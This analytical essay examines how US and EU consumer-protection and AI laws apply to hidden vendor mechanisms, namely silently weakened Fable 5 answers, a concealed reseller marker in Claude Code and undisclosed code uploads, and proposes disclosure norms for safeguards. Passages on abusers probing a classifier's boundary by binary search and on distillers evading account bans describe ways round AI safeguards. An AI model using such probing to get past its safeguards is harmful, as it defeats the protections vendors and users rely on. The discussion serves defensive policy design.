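Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC (1983) explained its test for deception in a letter to Congress. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their choice or use of a product. The FTC does not have to prove that anyone was misled, and it presumes that express claims are material. It judges the overall impression a message gives, so accurate fine print may not correct a misleading headline. If a company addresses a specialist audience, the FTC considers how a reasonable specialist would understand the message.

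*Statement of Acting Chairman Maureen K. Ohlhausen* (2017) describes two kinds of deceptive omission. One is the half-truth, a true statement that leaves a false impression, such as "Many people who take this sugar pill don't die of cancer". The other is failing to say that a product is unfit for its ordinary use. For example, a dealer who sells a normal-looking car with a top speed of 35 miles per hour must disclose that limit. Silence about anything else is a "pure omission", which the FTC can challenge as unfair but not as deceptive, even when the missing information would help consumers.

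Unfairness is harder to prove. As in the Sony BMG case, the FTC has to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, the injury is usually financial, though a risk to health or safety can also count. Trivial or speculative harm does not count, but a small harm to many people can. In *International Harvester*, a 1984 case about tractors that could spray hot fuel at the driver, the FTC found the maker's failure to warn buyers unfair but not deceptive.

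### Lenovo's advertising software

In August 2014 the computer maker Lenovo began selling laptops in the United States with VisualDiscovery, an advertising program made by a company called Superfish. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Lenovo (United States) Inc*, when a shopper's cursor passed over a picture of an owl pendant, the program displayed adverts for similar pendants. To do this on encrypted websites too, it intercepted all traffic between the browser and every site, decrypting and re-encrypting it, including passwords and medical information. It sent a smaller set of data to Superfish, such as the addresses of the pages visited.

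The program also installed its own certificate on the laptop, which made the browser accept any website certificate signed by Superfish as genuine. Every laptop had the same private key, protected by the same password, "komodia", which researchers cracked in less than an hour. An attacker with that key could impersonate a bank's website to any affected laptop.

Lenovo did not disclose VisualDiscovery to buyers before the sale. When the owner first visited a shopping site, a pop-up described the software as a way to find similar products and the best prices. Closing the pop-up counted as acceptance. Clicking a small opt-out link stopped the adverts but not the interception.

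The FTC accused Lenovo of deception because the pop-up described the shopping help but omitted the interception and the data sent to Superfish. It also charged that Lenovo acted unfairly by installing such software without adequate notice or consent and by failing to check its security. The final order required Lenovo to get customers' affirmative consent before software of this kind ran, and to maintain a security programme with outside audits for 20 years.

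More than 750,000 Americans had bought the laptops. The FTC imposed no fine because it cannot seek civil penalties for a first offence, as Next TV's *Lenovo Settles FTC Pop-Up Ad Software Complaint* explains. The states could seek them, and FOX 10 Phoenix's *Tech firm to pay $3.5M in settlement over preloaded software* lists 32 that took part in a joint settlement, which cost Lenovo less than $5 per laptop.

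The two commissioners who approved the FTC settlement disagreed about whether Lenovo had also deceived buyers by omission, a question that matters for AI. Terrell McSweeny thought it had, because it did not tell them that the program injected adverts and cut download speeds by almost 25%, according to a statement quoted by WRAL TechWire. Ohlhausen answered that Lenovo had disclosed the adverts, though badly, and that slower browsing did not make advertising software unfit for use. The law firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2017) points out that both relied on the same line from *International Harvester* about consumers' minimum expectations of a product. The FTC therefore has not settled whether a vendor deceives buyers when it makes a product somewhat worse and says nothing about its quality.

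### State laws and California's SB 53

Every state has its own consumer protection law, and most let both customers and the attorney general sue. Some states also have anti-spyware laws, like the one Texas used against Sony BMG. Most date from the 2000s and target acts such as recording keystrokes or disabling security software by deceptive means. California's version protects people who use a computer mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so it doesn't cover a developer's work laptop. Its definition of personal information includes names, card numbers and home addresses but not time zones.

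California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a report with each new model covering its intended uses and any generally applicable restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their assessments of those risks for each model. The law defines catastrophic risks roughly as events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

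SB 53 does not require a developer to tell a user that a safeguard has acted. Anthropic's passage about Fable 5 on page 13 of the system card may well have satisfied the duty to publish restrictions, because the law requires the report to be conspicuous but not each restriction within it. Developers may also redact some of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. SB 53 would normally not cover a marker used to detect resellers, or an upload that feeds a documentation tool, because these have so little to do with catastrophic risk.

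### Reading a user's device in the European Union

Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, the rule behind cookie banners, covers any software that stores or reads information on a user's device. The company must give the user clear and comprehensive information and then get their consent. Consent isn't required if the company needs the access to transmit a communication, or if the access is strictly necessary for an online service the user has explicitly requested. The rule protects the device, not only personal data, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in *Planet49* (2019), so it covers source code files as well as names.

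National authorities enforce the rule, and their joint body, the European Data Protection Board, interprets it broadly. In its 2024 guidelines, the board said that software gains access to a device when it instructs the device to send back information. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the rule into the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) where personal data are involved, and adding a security exception.

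Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues examined nine chatbots in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* and found that some trackers started only after the user accepted non-essential cookies. Even so, six of the nine websites passed material such as conversation links, titles, prompts or screenshots to outside companies. The researchers assessed these practices under EU law and notified the data protection authorities.

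When a company collects personal data from someone, the GDPR requires it to explain at that time why it wants the data, on what legal basis, who will receive it and how long the company will keep it. The company doesn't always need consent. It can rely on a "legitimate interest", and the regulation's preamble names fraud prevention as one, but it must still tell people about the processing. National or EU law can limit this duty, for instance to protect a criminal investigation, but a company can't exempt itself.

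The GDPR goes further if a company makes a fully automated decision with serious consequences, such as closing an account someone depends on for their livelihood. That person can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that this means an intelligible explanation of how the company actually used the person's data. If the company claims trade secrecy, an authority or court has to weigh that claim against the person's right to an explanation.

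### Misleading omissions and the AI Act

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids traders to leave out, hide or delay material information that the average consumer needs, if this is likely to change a decision the consumer makes, such as whether to keep paying for a subscription. The ban is wider than the American rule as Ohlhausen described it, because an omission can break it without turning a statement into a half-truth. Italy applied its national version of the directive to Apple. The directive protects only consumers, not companies or people who buy a product for their work.

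Under the Digital Content Directive of 2019, a trader can change a digital service mid-contract only for a valid reason stated in the contract, and must tell the consumer clearly. If the change makes the service more than slightly worse, the trader must give advance notice, and the consumer can usually end the contract without charge.

Most of the disclosure the AI Act requires goes to officials and other businesses. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, which the Commission's AI Office can request. They must also give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. A developer that signs its safety chapter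 sends the AI Office a report on each of these most powerful models, but has to publish a summary only where that helps manage systemic risk. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on model developers since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Rules on labelling also took effect that month. Vendors must make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system, and must mark AI-generated content so that a machine can detect it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* that Anthropic signed a separate code on marking and began to watermark Claude's output everywhere, not just in Europe. None of this requires a vendor to tell users which safeguard has acted on a request, or that a weaker model has answered it.

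### The duty to give reasons

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU law that comes closest to requiring notice at the point of use. It applies to hosting services, which store information that users provide. A host that restricts a user's content because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms must send that user a clear and specific statement of reasons. Restrictions include removing a post, demoting it so that fewer people see it, stopping payments and closing the account. The preamble extends the requirement to "shadow banning", in which the user does not know about the restriction. The host must state the facts it relied on, the rule it applied, the ways to appeal and whether it used automated tools.

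In July 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled that X had broken Article 17 by reducing the visibility of Dutch researcher Danny Mekić's account without a proper explanation.

The exceptions are narrow, and there is no general one for anti-abuse features. A host need not give reasons if it has no electronic contact details for the user, if the content is deceptive, high-volume commercial material, or if it is carrying out an official order, to which other rules apply. The second exception means hosts don't have to tell spammers how they were detected.

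Article 17 does not cover most of what an AI agent does. A model's answer is not content the user has stored with the vendor, and a vendor that weakens the answer has not restricted anything the user published. AI companies host some material, such as conversations that users share through a public link, and would have to explain why they removed it. Lawyers could argue about whether private chats and uploaded projects also make a chatbot a hosting service. Even if they do, Article 17 would not help a suspected reseller whose account Anthropic closed, because Anthropic would have acted on how the customer used the account, not on content the customer provided.

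### A silently weakened answer

If the FTC had challenged Fable 5's original limits on AI development work, its best argument would have been that the launch post was a half-truth and that page 13 of the system card did not correct the impression it gave. In the post, Anthropic promised to announce every fallback but did not mention the silent limits.

Anthropic would have had reasonable answers. The promise covered only fallbacks, and the people most affected were AI developers, specialists who might be expected to read a system card. The outcome would be hard to predict.

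Perversely, a vendor that published nothing and made no promises might be harder to charge under the deception test than one that disclosed more, because its silence would be a pure omission unless the weakened product was unfit for use. Code with deliberate faults seems close to the 35-mile-per-hour car, while an answer that merely leaves out the model's best idea is more like Lenovo's slower browsing, on which the commissioners split.

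The FTC's ban on unfair practices could fill this gap, because users can't avoid a harm they don't know about. But it would be difficult to prove that the harm is substantial. If a model answered 10 million requests a day and the vendor weakened 0.03% of the answers, that would be 3,000 weakened answers a day. If each wasted half an hour of a developer's time, developers would lose 1,500 hours a day, enough to count as substantial because a small harm to many people can qualify. Only the vendor would have the records to prove this, and the FTC would also have to weigh the lost time against any reduction in risk from weakening the answers.

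In the EU, an individual who paid for Fable 5 for private use could have relied on the ban on misleading omissions, provided the limits were material to that person. The ban doesn't cover most people who build frontier models, because they do it for a living. Companies that build products on Fable 5 could point to the AI Act's duty to disclose a model's "limitations", because a deliberate restriction on what a model will do well is hard to separate from those. Anthropic could reply that it had published the restriction in general terms and that the Act protects trade secrets. How much detail the duty requires remains unsettled.

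Private lawsuits in the United States are raising related questions. Law360's *Anthropic Lied About Pricier Plans, Claude Max Users Say* describes a proposed class action by subscribers who allege that plans advertised as offering five and 20 times the usage of cheaper plans gave them far less. Anthropic responded that the subscribers had ignored the actual wording of its promises. In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in California dismissed part of the case but let the rest proceed because the advertising was "plausibly misleading", according to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations are true.

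A suit against the AI search company Perplexity alleges something closer to silent degradation. Two users claim that the company sold fixed-term subscriptions and then, without notice, "dramatically" cut what customers could use, according to Law360's *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim*. Both suits concern the amount of service or the available functions, which customers can notice and document far more easily than a decline in the quality of some answers.

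### A concealed identifying signal

A deception case over the marker in Claude Code would be weak in the United States. Anthropic's privacy policy mentioned time zones and connection data, so the FTC would have to argue that the purpose of the check, or the fact that it was disguised, would have mattered to customers. An unfairness case would be no easier, since nobody has shown that the marker injured a legitimate user. The strongest claim would probably come from a company that lost its account because of a false match.

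EU law is less favourable to the marker. Claude Code can't work without reading the date and the address it sends requests to, but comparing the time zone and address with a list of suspects, and passing on the result, serves Anthropic. In a 2012 opinion, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that what is "strictly necessary" depends on the user's point of view, not the provider's. On that reading, Anthropic needed consent from users in Europe whose clients ran the check, including people with an ordinary company gateway.

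The argument for requiring consent seems stronger, though a court might disagree. Anthropic's lawyers could answer that, under the same opinion, some security measures don't need consent, such as detecting repeated failed logins, and that a service can't survive without fraud protection. But a login check protects the user's own account, while the marker protected Anthropic from some of its users.

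The GDPR probably applied as well, because the three bits reached Anthropic with a request from an identifiable account or network address. If so, Anthropic had to state the purpose of the check, but not the details of how it worked. It has been similarly open about the watermark in Claude's output, which readers also can't see.

### An undisclosed upload

The law is clearest on undisclosed uploads. If xAI marketed Grok Build as not transmitting code, as The Next Web reported, that was an express claim, which the FTC presumes to be material. A privacy switch that leaves the upload running resembles Lenovo's opt-out link. The unfairness charge over Lenovo's data collection also fits, because users of Grok Build and ZCode could not reasonably avoid an upload they did not know about, and exposing passwords creates a concrete risk. The main doubt is whether every affected developer counts as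 a consumer. The FTC has treated small businesses as consumers, but a large company would more likely rely on its contract.

Under the ePrivacy Directive, an agent does not need consent to read the files required for a task the user has given it, but replying "OK" does not require the whole project. Zhipu could argue that its wiki required an upload, but only for users who had asked for a wiki, and it would still have to justify sending the project's history. Both vendors therefore appear to have needed consent from users in the EU.

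The GDPR also poses problems because a Git history normally records each contributor's name and email address. A vendor may collect only the personal data its purpose requires, and many of these contributors will never have used the agent. A vendor that processes this data for a business customer may act only on that customer's instructions. If it copies the data for its own purposes, it takes on the full legal responsibilities of a company that decides how personal data is used.

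### What authorities have done so far

By early December 2026, no American or European authority had publicly charged an AI company over any of these mechanisms, and China's warning about Claude Code carried no penalty. The FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, but Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) links the inquiry to AI agents that had hacked outside websites, not to hidden features.

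Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that on 14 October the FTC sent each company under inquiry a demand of more than 50 pages for documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC would need these documents to compare what a vendor promised with what its software did. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that on 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. By then, a group of state attorneys general had sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of ChatGPT.

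The closest European case concerns Grok Bot, an AI agent from the social network X. Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked X to stop training AI models on information the agent had gathered about other people, and X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). The regulator objected to how X used the data, so the case does not settle what an agent has to disclose before collecting data.

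## Disclosure norms for safety and anti-abuse features

American and European law rarely requires a vendor to tell a user that a safeguard has just acted, so AI labs mostly decide for themselves how much to disclose. They have a serious reason to disclose little, since people who abuse a service adapt to what they know about its defences.

### The case for secrecy

The distillers that Anthropic described in February 2026 soon replaced banned accounts, and one lab switched to a new Claude model within a day of its release. Opponents who adapt this quickly would use a published detection rule to avoid detection.

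Public authorities withhold details for the same reason. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) calls this worry "the gaming trope" and cites the usual examples, tax audits and airport searches, where the method of selection "may need to be partly opaque". In *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications of public sector machine learning* (2017), tax-fraud modellers worried mainly that their models' weights would become less useful if the public could see them. US law bars banks from telling customers that they have reported a transaction as suspicious, since a money launderer who knew could move the funds.

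Notices can also help attackers probe a safeguard, which was Anthropic's reason for hiding Fable 5's limits on AI development.

### Why detection secrets leak

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learned everything about it except the key. An army can replace a stolen key quickly, but not its whole system of encryption. Similarly, a vendor can change a fraud detector's threshold or list of suspect addresses overnight, though neither is a key in Kerckhoffs's sense. If the detector stops working as soon as people learn it exists, the vendor has built it badly.

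According to Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, Swire concluded in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) that secrecy does little against attackers who can easily probe a system, and makes more sense when probing is difficult, impossible or pointless. Claude Code's hidden marker was easy to probe because every user had a copy of the program. A classifier on a vendor's server is harder to study because each attempt requires a request to the server and might lose the attacker their account.

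*Strategic classification* is the study of rules that sort people who can change their behaviour in response. In the basic model, one side publishes a rule and the other decides whether to adapt. An abuser adapts if

v > c

where v is the value of getting past the rule and c is the cost of the change. For example, a reseller who earns $500 a month through a listed web address will gladly pay $10 for a new one. If the rule instead looks for unusual volume, the reseller may have to spread the same traffic over ten times as many paid accounts, which could cost more than the business earns. Publishing a rule therefore does most harm when abusers can cheaply change whatever the rule looks at. The Claude Code marker depended on secrecy because it relied on an address and a time zone, which are both easy to change.

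*Strategic Classification* (2015), which introduced this model, warns that secrecy is "not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its results. It also accepts that some classifiers may need secrecy to perform well. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) adds that people who can't see a rule try to learn it and then game the version they have learned.

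Secrecy can even cause more mistakes. In the model used by *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), people who can't see the current rule respond to a weighted average of past ones. The higher the number γ, the more weight they give to older versions. Hiding the rule can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by

1 / (1 − γ)

which is ten if γ is 0.9. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) offers an explanation for a related result about random choices. Hiding those choices helps against a pure adversary, but many people's interests partly match the decision-maker's, and hiding makes their behaviour harder to steer. A distiller is close to a pure adversary. A company with an unusual but permitted gateway is not, and would probably change its set-up to avoid suspicion if it knew how. These are mathematical models with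 idealised users, and nobody has measured the effect at an AI lab.

Honest users are also less likely than abusers to uncover a secret rule, because abusers expect detection and test for it, while a wrongly flagged customer doesn't know there is anything to test.

### A test for secrecy

A vendor can compare these effects with a simple test. Keeping something secret pays only if

B > p × L + H

where B is the value of the extra abuse that secrecy prevents, p is the chance that outsiders discover the secret, L is the loss if they do, and H is the added harm to false positives. B covers only the difference between a secret feature and an open one, since the open one would also stop some abuse. H likewise covers only the harm that comes from not knowing, such as the hours a customer spends looking for a fault in the wrong place.

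Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that a secret check prevents $2 million of abuse a year and an open one would prevent $1.4 million, so B is $600,000. Outsiders have a 30% chance of finding the check within the year, which would cost the vendor $1.5 million in lost business and legal trouble. The check wrongly flags 2,000 customers, and each loses an extra $100 because the vendor doesn't tell them. Then

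p × L + H = 0.3 × $1,500,000 + 2,000 × $100 = $650,000

and secrecy does more harm than good. But $450,000 of this falls on the vendor and $200,000 on its customers. A vendor that counted only its own losses would compare $600,000 with $450,000 and hide the check.

The result depends heavily on p, the chance of discovery. If p were 10%, the right-hand side would fall to $350,000 and secrecy would pay. The break-even point with these numbers is about 27%. Vendors therefore have a stronger case for secrecy about systems on their own servers than about code on a user's laptop.

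Secrecy also loses value over time, because abusers gradually work out what has changed. Suppose it is worth $100,000 in the first month and a fifth less in each month after that. If a 3% monthly chance of discovery costs $45,000 a month on average, and the harm to customers adds about $17,000, secrecy costs about $62,000 a month. It is worth slightly more than that in the third month ($64,000) but less in the fourth ($51,000).

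For a safeguard against biological weapons, B could be so large that almost any secrecy would seem to pass if the vendor applied the test to the safeguard as a whole. But the vendor can usually apply the test separately to each thing it might disclose, and B is often close to zero for most of them.

### Five things a vendor can disclose

| What the vendor discloses | Example from the Claude Code marker | Proposed default |
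|---|---|---|
| That the feature exists | Claude Code checks for unauthorised resale | Public |
| What it does to the user | Whether a match leads to a block, a review or nothing | Public, with notice when it acts |
| What data it sends | Three yes-or-no results | Public |
| What kind of conduct triggers it | Using an address linked to a reseller or an unsupported company | Public in general terms |
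| The exact rules | The lists of domains and keywords | Private, with outside review |

Abusers gain very little from learning that a feature exists, because anyone running thousands of fraudulent accounts already assumes the vendor is looking for them. They learn what the feature does when it acts on them, and they can capture their own traffic to see what data the client sends. Honest users are much less likely to do any of this, so they gain the most from disclosure.

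A general description of the suspect conduct reveals more, but Anthropic has already published one for distillation. It also disclosed that shared payment methods and coordinated timing had linked DeepSeek's accounts. Anthropic evidently judged that it could reveal this much and still catch distillers. It shared the more detailed technical indicators only with other labs, cloud providers and authorities.

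There is more reason to keep the exact rules private, because resellers could use a list of suspect domains to see which addresses to avoid. A wrongly flagged company needs to know only that its own address caused the problem. Similarly, American lenders that refuse someone credit generally have to give the main reasons, such as a short employment history, but don't have to publish their scoring formula.

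Anthropic's watermark for text written by Claude shows that a company can disclose a signal even when readers can't see it. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that the watermark exists, which models apply it and where it fails. It says that heavy editing, paraphrasing or translation can make the mark undetectable, which is useful to anyone who wants to remove it. Anthropic restricts the detector to eligible organisations such as regulators, news media, researchers and fact-checkers, and to some business customers. An EU code of practice prompted much of this openness, so this example is better evidence that such disclosure is practical than that labs would choose it unprompted.

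### Eight proposed norms

The following norms are proposals, though some labs already follow parts of them.

1. A vendor should never deliberately weaken an answer without telling the user.
2. When a safeguard or anti-abuse feature restricts a user, the vendor should tell them at that moment and give a reason code.
3. A client should send data in documented fields, not in concealed signals.
4. A vendor should keep a dated public register of its safeguards and anti-abuse features.
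5. Every experiment on users should have an end date.
6. A setting should stop whatever its label suggests it stops.
7. A vendor should let users appeal and should publish its error rates.
8. An independent reviewer should examine whatever the vendor keeps secret.

### Restrictions and reason codes

A vendor that doesn't want to give its best answer can refuse, pass the request openly to a weaker model, or label the answer as limited. The hardest case for a complete ban on silent degradation is a request for help with a biological weapon, where a subtly wrong answer might waste an attacker's time. But a refusal also withholds the information, so silence mainly makes probing harder. If the classifier mistakenly flags a vaccine researcher, the researcher might act on the wrong answer. Anthropic chose visible fallbacks for biology. An exception for these requests would also revive the doubts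 that Fable 5's hidden limits raised among users.

If a limit applies to every customer, such as a cap on the length of replies, the vendor can describe it once in the documentation instead of giving notice every time. Notice is necessary when the vendor decides whether to apply a limit request by request or account by account.

A reason code is a short label that both people and programs can read. It should identify the feature and the broad reason, and come with a plain sentence explaining what happened and how to appeal. Fable 5's revised refusals include a reason category, and the EU's Digital Services Act already requires online hosts to explain many restrictions. With a code, a company can count how often its software triggers each safeguard, and a researcher can remove affected answers from a test.

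The Santa Clara Principles are an older precedent. Academics and civil society groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, wrote them in 2018 for platforms that remove posts or suspend accounts. Under the principles, companies should publish figures on removals, notify each affected user and offer a meaningful appeal. The notice should name the rule the user broke and explain how the company detected the breach. A 2021 revision allows exceptions, such as for spam and malware, provided the company's public rules set them out. AI labs could adopt the same structure, though they would have to extend it from what users publish to the answers users receive.

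### Telemetry, settings and experiments

Thereallo proposed replacing Claude Code's punctuation marks with a documented telemetry field, but a dishonest reseller could delete or falsify that field. If the field is missing, the vendor can ask the customer for verification, which makes deletion less useful. Some honest gateways also remove fields they don't recognise, so the vendor should explain the problem before closing an account. Falsification is harder to prevent, because a reseller who controls the client can make it report anything. The vendor then has to rely on evidence that abusers can't change as easily, such as patterns of volume and payment.

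A privacy setting should take effect before data leaves the user's machine, unless its label clearly states otherwise. The settings in Grok Build and ZCode did not do this. A vendor can catch this problem before release by running cereblab's traffic test with the setting turned off. If the vendor also published the test, customers could repeat it with each new version. If an anti-abuse check must stay on, the vendor should say so instead of offering a switch that controls something else.

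Experiments need end dates because teams put off removing them. According to Belanger, Anthropic's team did this with the Claude Code marker. A client could contain an expiry date after which the check stops automatically. With a 30-day limit, Anthropic would have had to renew the marker twice to keep it for three months, and someone would have had to decide each time whether it was still useful.

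A vendor should also disclose the experiment when it ends. Even if the vendor quietly removes the code, outsiders can still discover it by examining old versions. Noqta reports that Claude Code's official changelog did not mention the marker's removal.

### A register that outsiders can check

Each entry in the public register should give a feature's purpose, the products and versions it affects, what it does to users, what data it sends and how to appeal. It should also include the dates the vendor introduced, changed and removed the feature. Customers could then compare a sudden change in their results with a list of known causes.

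Labs have already published some of this material. Anthropic has posted the system prompts of its Claude apps since 2024. xAI began publishing Grok's in May 2025, after an unauthorised change led the chatbot to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Readers can compare versions of published prompts, but the prompts don't cover classifiers, steering vectors or fine-tuning. The list of changes in Anthropic's revised system card for Fable 5 is closer to a register, and is detailed enough to include the deletion of the word "further" from one section. A useful register would also show the old wording beside the new.

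Vendors should not be able to rewrite the register without anyone noticing, as Zhipu did when it deleted its changelog entry about ZCode's uploads. A hash function can help by turning a text of any length into a short fingerprint. In practice, nobody can find a different text with the same fingerprint. If each register entry includes the fingerprint of the one before, altering an entry changes every later fingerprint, and anyone who saved a recent one can detect the alteration.

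The same method works for rules that stay private. On the day the rules take effect, the vendor publishes

h = hash(rules + r)

where r is a long random number that it keeps secret. Without r, a reseller could guess likely lists of domains and check whether any produced the same fingerprint. The vendor later gives the rules and r to a reviewer, who recalculates h and confirms that the vendor committed to those exact rules on that date. The calculation can't show that the vendor's servers actually used the rules, so the reviewer also needs access to the servers' records.

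### Appeals and error rates

An appeal should reach a person who can change the outcome, and the user should get an answer with reasons. Appeals also help the vendor by revealing mistakes it missed in testing.

Error rates are easy to present misleadingly. Suppose a service has a million accounts, of which 1,000 are abusive. Its detector catches 90% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the legitimate ones, so it flags 900 abusive accounts and 4,995 legitimate ones. The vendor could truthfully advertise that 99.5% of legitimate accounts are unaffected, even though about 85% of the accounts it flags are legitimate. Vendors should therefore publish both the share of legitimate accounts they flag and the share of flags that are wrong.

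Successful appeals reveal only some of the errors, because many people don't appeal. A vendor can get a better estimate by having staff review a random sample of flags. In this example, a sample of 400 would usually give the share of wrong flags to within about 3.5 percentage points. The reviewers will still misjudge some accounts, so the vendor should report how they decided and how many cases they left unresolved.

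The published figures for Fable 5 provide little information by this standard. Fewer than 5% of sessions had a fallback, but this measures how often interventions occurred, not how often they were mistaken. Anthropic also did not quantify the false positives it expected from the invisible limits.

### Reviewing what stays secret

If a vendor keeps its exact rules private, the public needs someone else to check that the rules match their stated purpose. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a similar reason for letting evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. The company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

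In October 2026 Anthropic began giving employee-like access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that they have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model design. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

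Those terms are clearly better than earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on an internal document, and Anthropic could have blocked its publication, though it made no redactions.

Even limited reviews have produced real criticism. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but found the company's evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

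OpenAI grants less access. In November 2026 it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months, with the right to explain publicly what limited its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but it may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

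Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses tighter limits. The pilot lasts six weeks, OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

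Most of this work concerns models that might deceive or act against their developers. A reviewer of hidden mechanisms would instead compare the public register with the software and with the switches the vendor can operate remotely, check who can add a target and why, and examine a random sample of decisions. If 1% of decisions served an undeclared purpose, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. Uber's misuse in Portland would have been far easier to find, because a sample of any two accounts it tagged there would have included an official.

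The reviewer should also watch the vendor's staff, who know the secret rules and may have their own reasons not to apply them as intended. One person interviewed for *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity* worried that tax auditors who discovered a fraud might wait for it to grow before acting.

### The Claude Code marker as an open notice

Anthropic could have announced the marker in the release notes for the version that introduced it. Under the proposed norms, the entry might have read:

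> Claude Code now checks for unauthorised resale. If you use a custom API address, the client checks it against a private list of suspected resellers and unsupported companies, and checks whether your computer is set to a Chinese time zone. It adds three yes-or-no results to your requests in the field "gateway_check", but not the address itself. You cannot turn this check off while you use a custom address. The check does not run if you connect directly to Anthropic. This experiment ends on 2 May unless we announce an extension here.

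The request would then contain a readable field instead of an altered apostrophe:

`gateway_check: domain_match=yes, keyword_match=no, timezone_match=no`

A company whose address matched would also see a notice in the program:

> Your custom API address matches our list of suspected resellers (reason code: GATEWAY_MATCH). We have not changed your model or weakened its answers. If this is your company's own gateway, please ask us to correct the list. If you do not respond within 14 days, we may ask you to verify your account.

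The second message would be accurate only if a match led to a request for verification. Anthropic has not explained what it did with the real markers, so an accurate notice might have been different. In the EU, the company would probably also have needed to ask for consent before the check ran.

The new version carries the same three bits and keeps the lists private. A determined reader can still extract the lists from the client, as developers did with the originals. Anthropic could move them to its own servers, but the client would then have to send the customer's address there, which may reveal the name of a company or an internal system. Checking on the user's machine exposes more about the detector but less about the customer, which seems the better choice for a feature that mostly encounters legitimate gateways.

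### Tipping off abusers

A notice does help some abusers. A vendor tracing a network of accounts may want to watch it for a while before revealing that it has noticed, and a short delay is reasonable. The delay could last up to 30 days, with each case recorded for the outside reviewer. During that time the vendor could watch or block an account but not secretly weaken the answers it receives. The vendor has a reason to finish quickly, because abuse can continue while it watches. At the rate Anthropic alleged against Alibaba, 30 more days would have allowed about 19 million further exchanges.

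Vendors can also make probing harder without hiding the notices. They can limit how many flagged requests an account may send, keep reason codes broad, and randomly vary the classifier's threshold. In a simplified example, an attacker searches 1,000 positions along a line for the boundary between permitted and forbidden requests. If every notice is reliable, the attacker can halve the range each time and find the boundary in about ten attempts. If random variation makes a fifth of the notices misleading, the attacker needs at least 36 attempts on average, because each notice then provides only about 0.28 bits of information instead of one. Real prompts vary in many more ways, which makes the search harder. But random variation also causes errors for honest users near the boundary, so vendors should use it sparingly.

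According to Anthropic, Fable 5's visible limits flag more people by mistake than the hidden ones would have, but those people can at least switch to another model or appeal.

### Notices that nobody reads

Most customers will never open a register of safeguards, but a few specialists can read it and warn the rest, as happened with the Fable 5 system card. A register would save those specialists from searching hundreds of pages.

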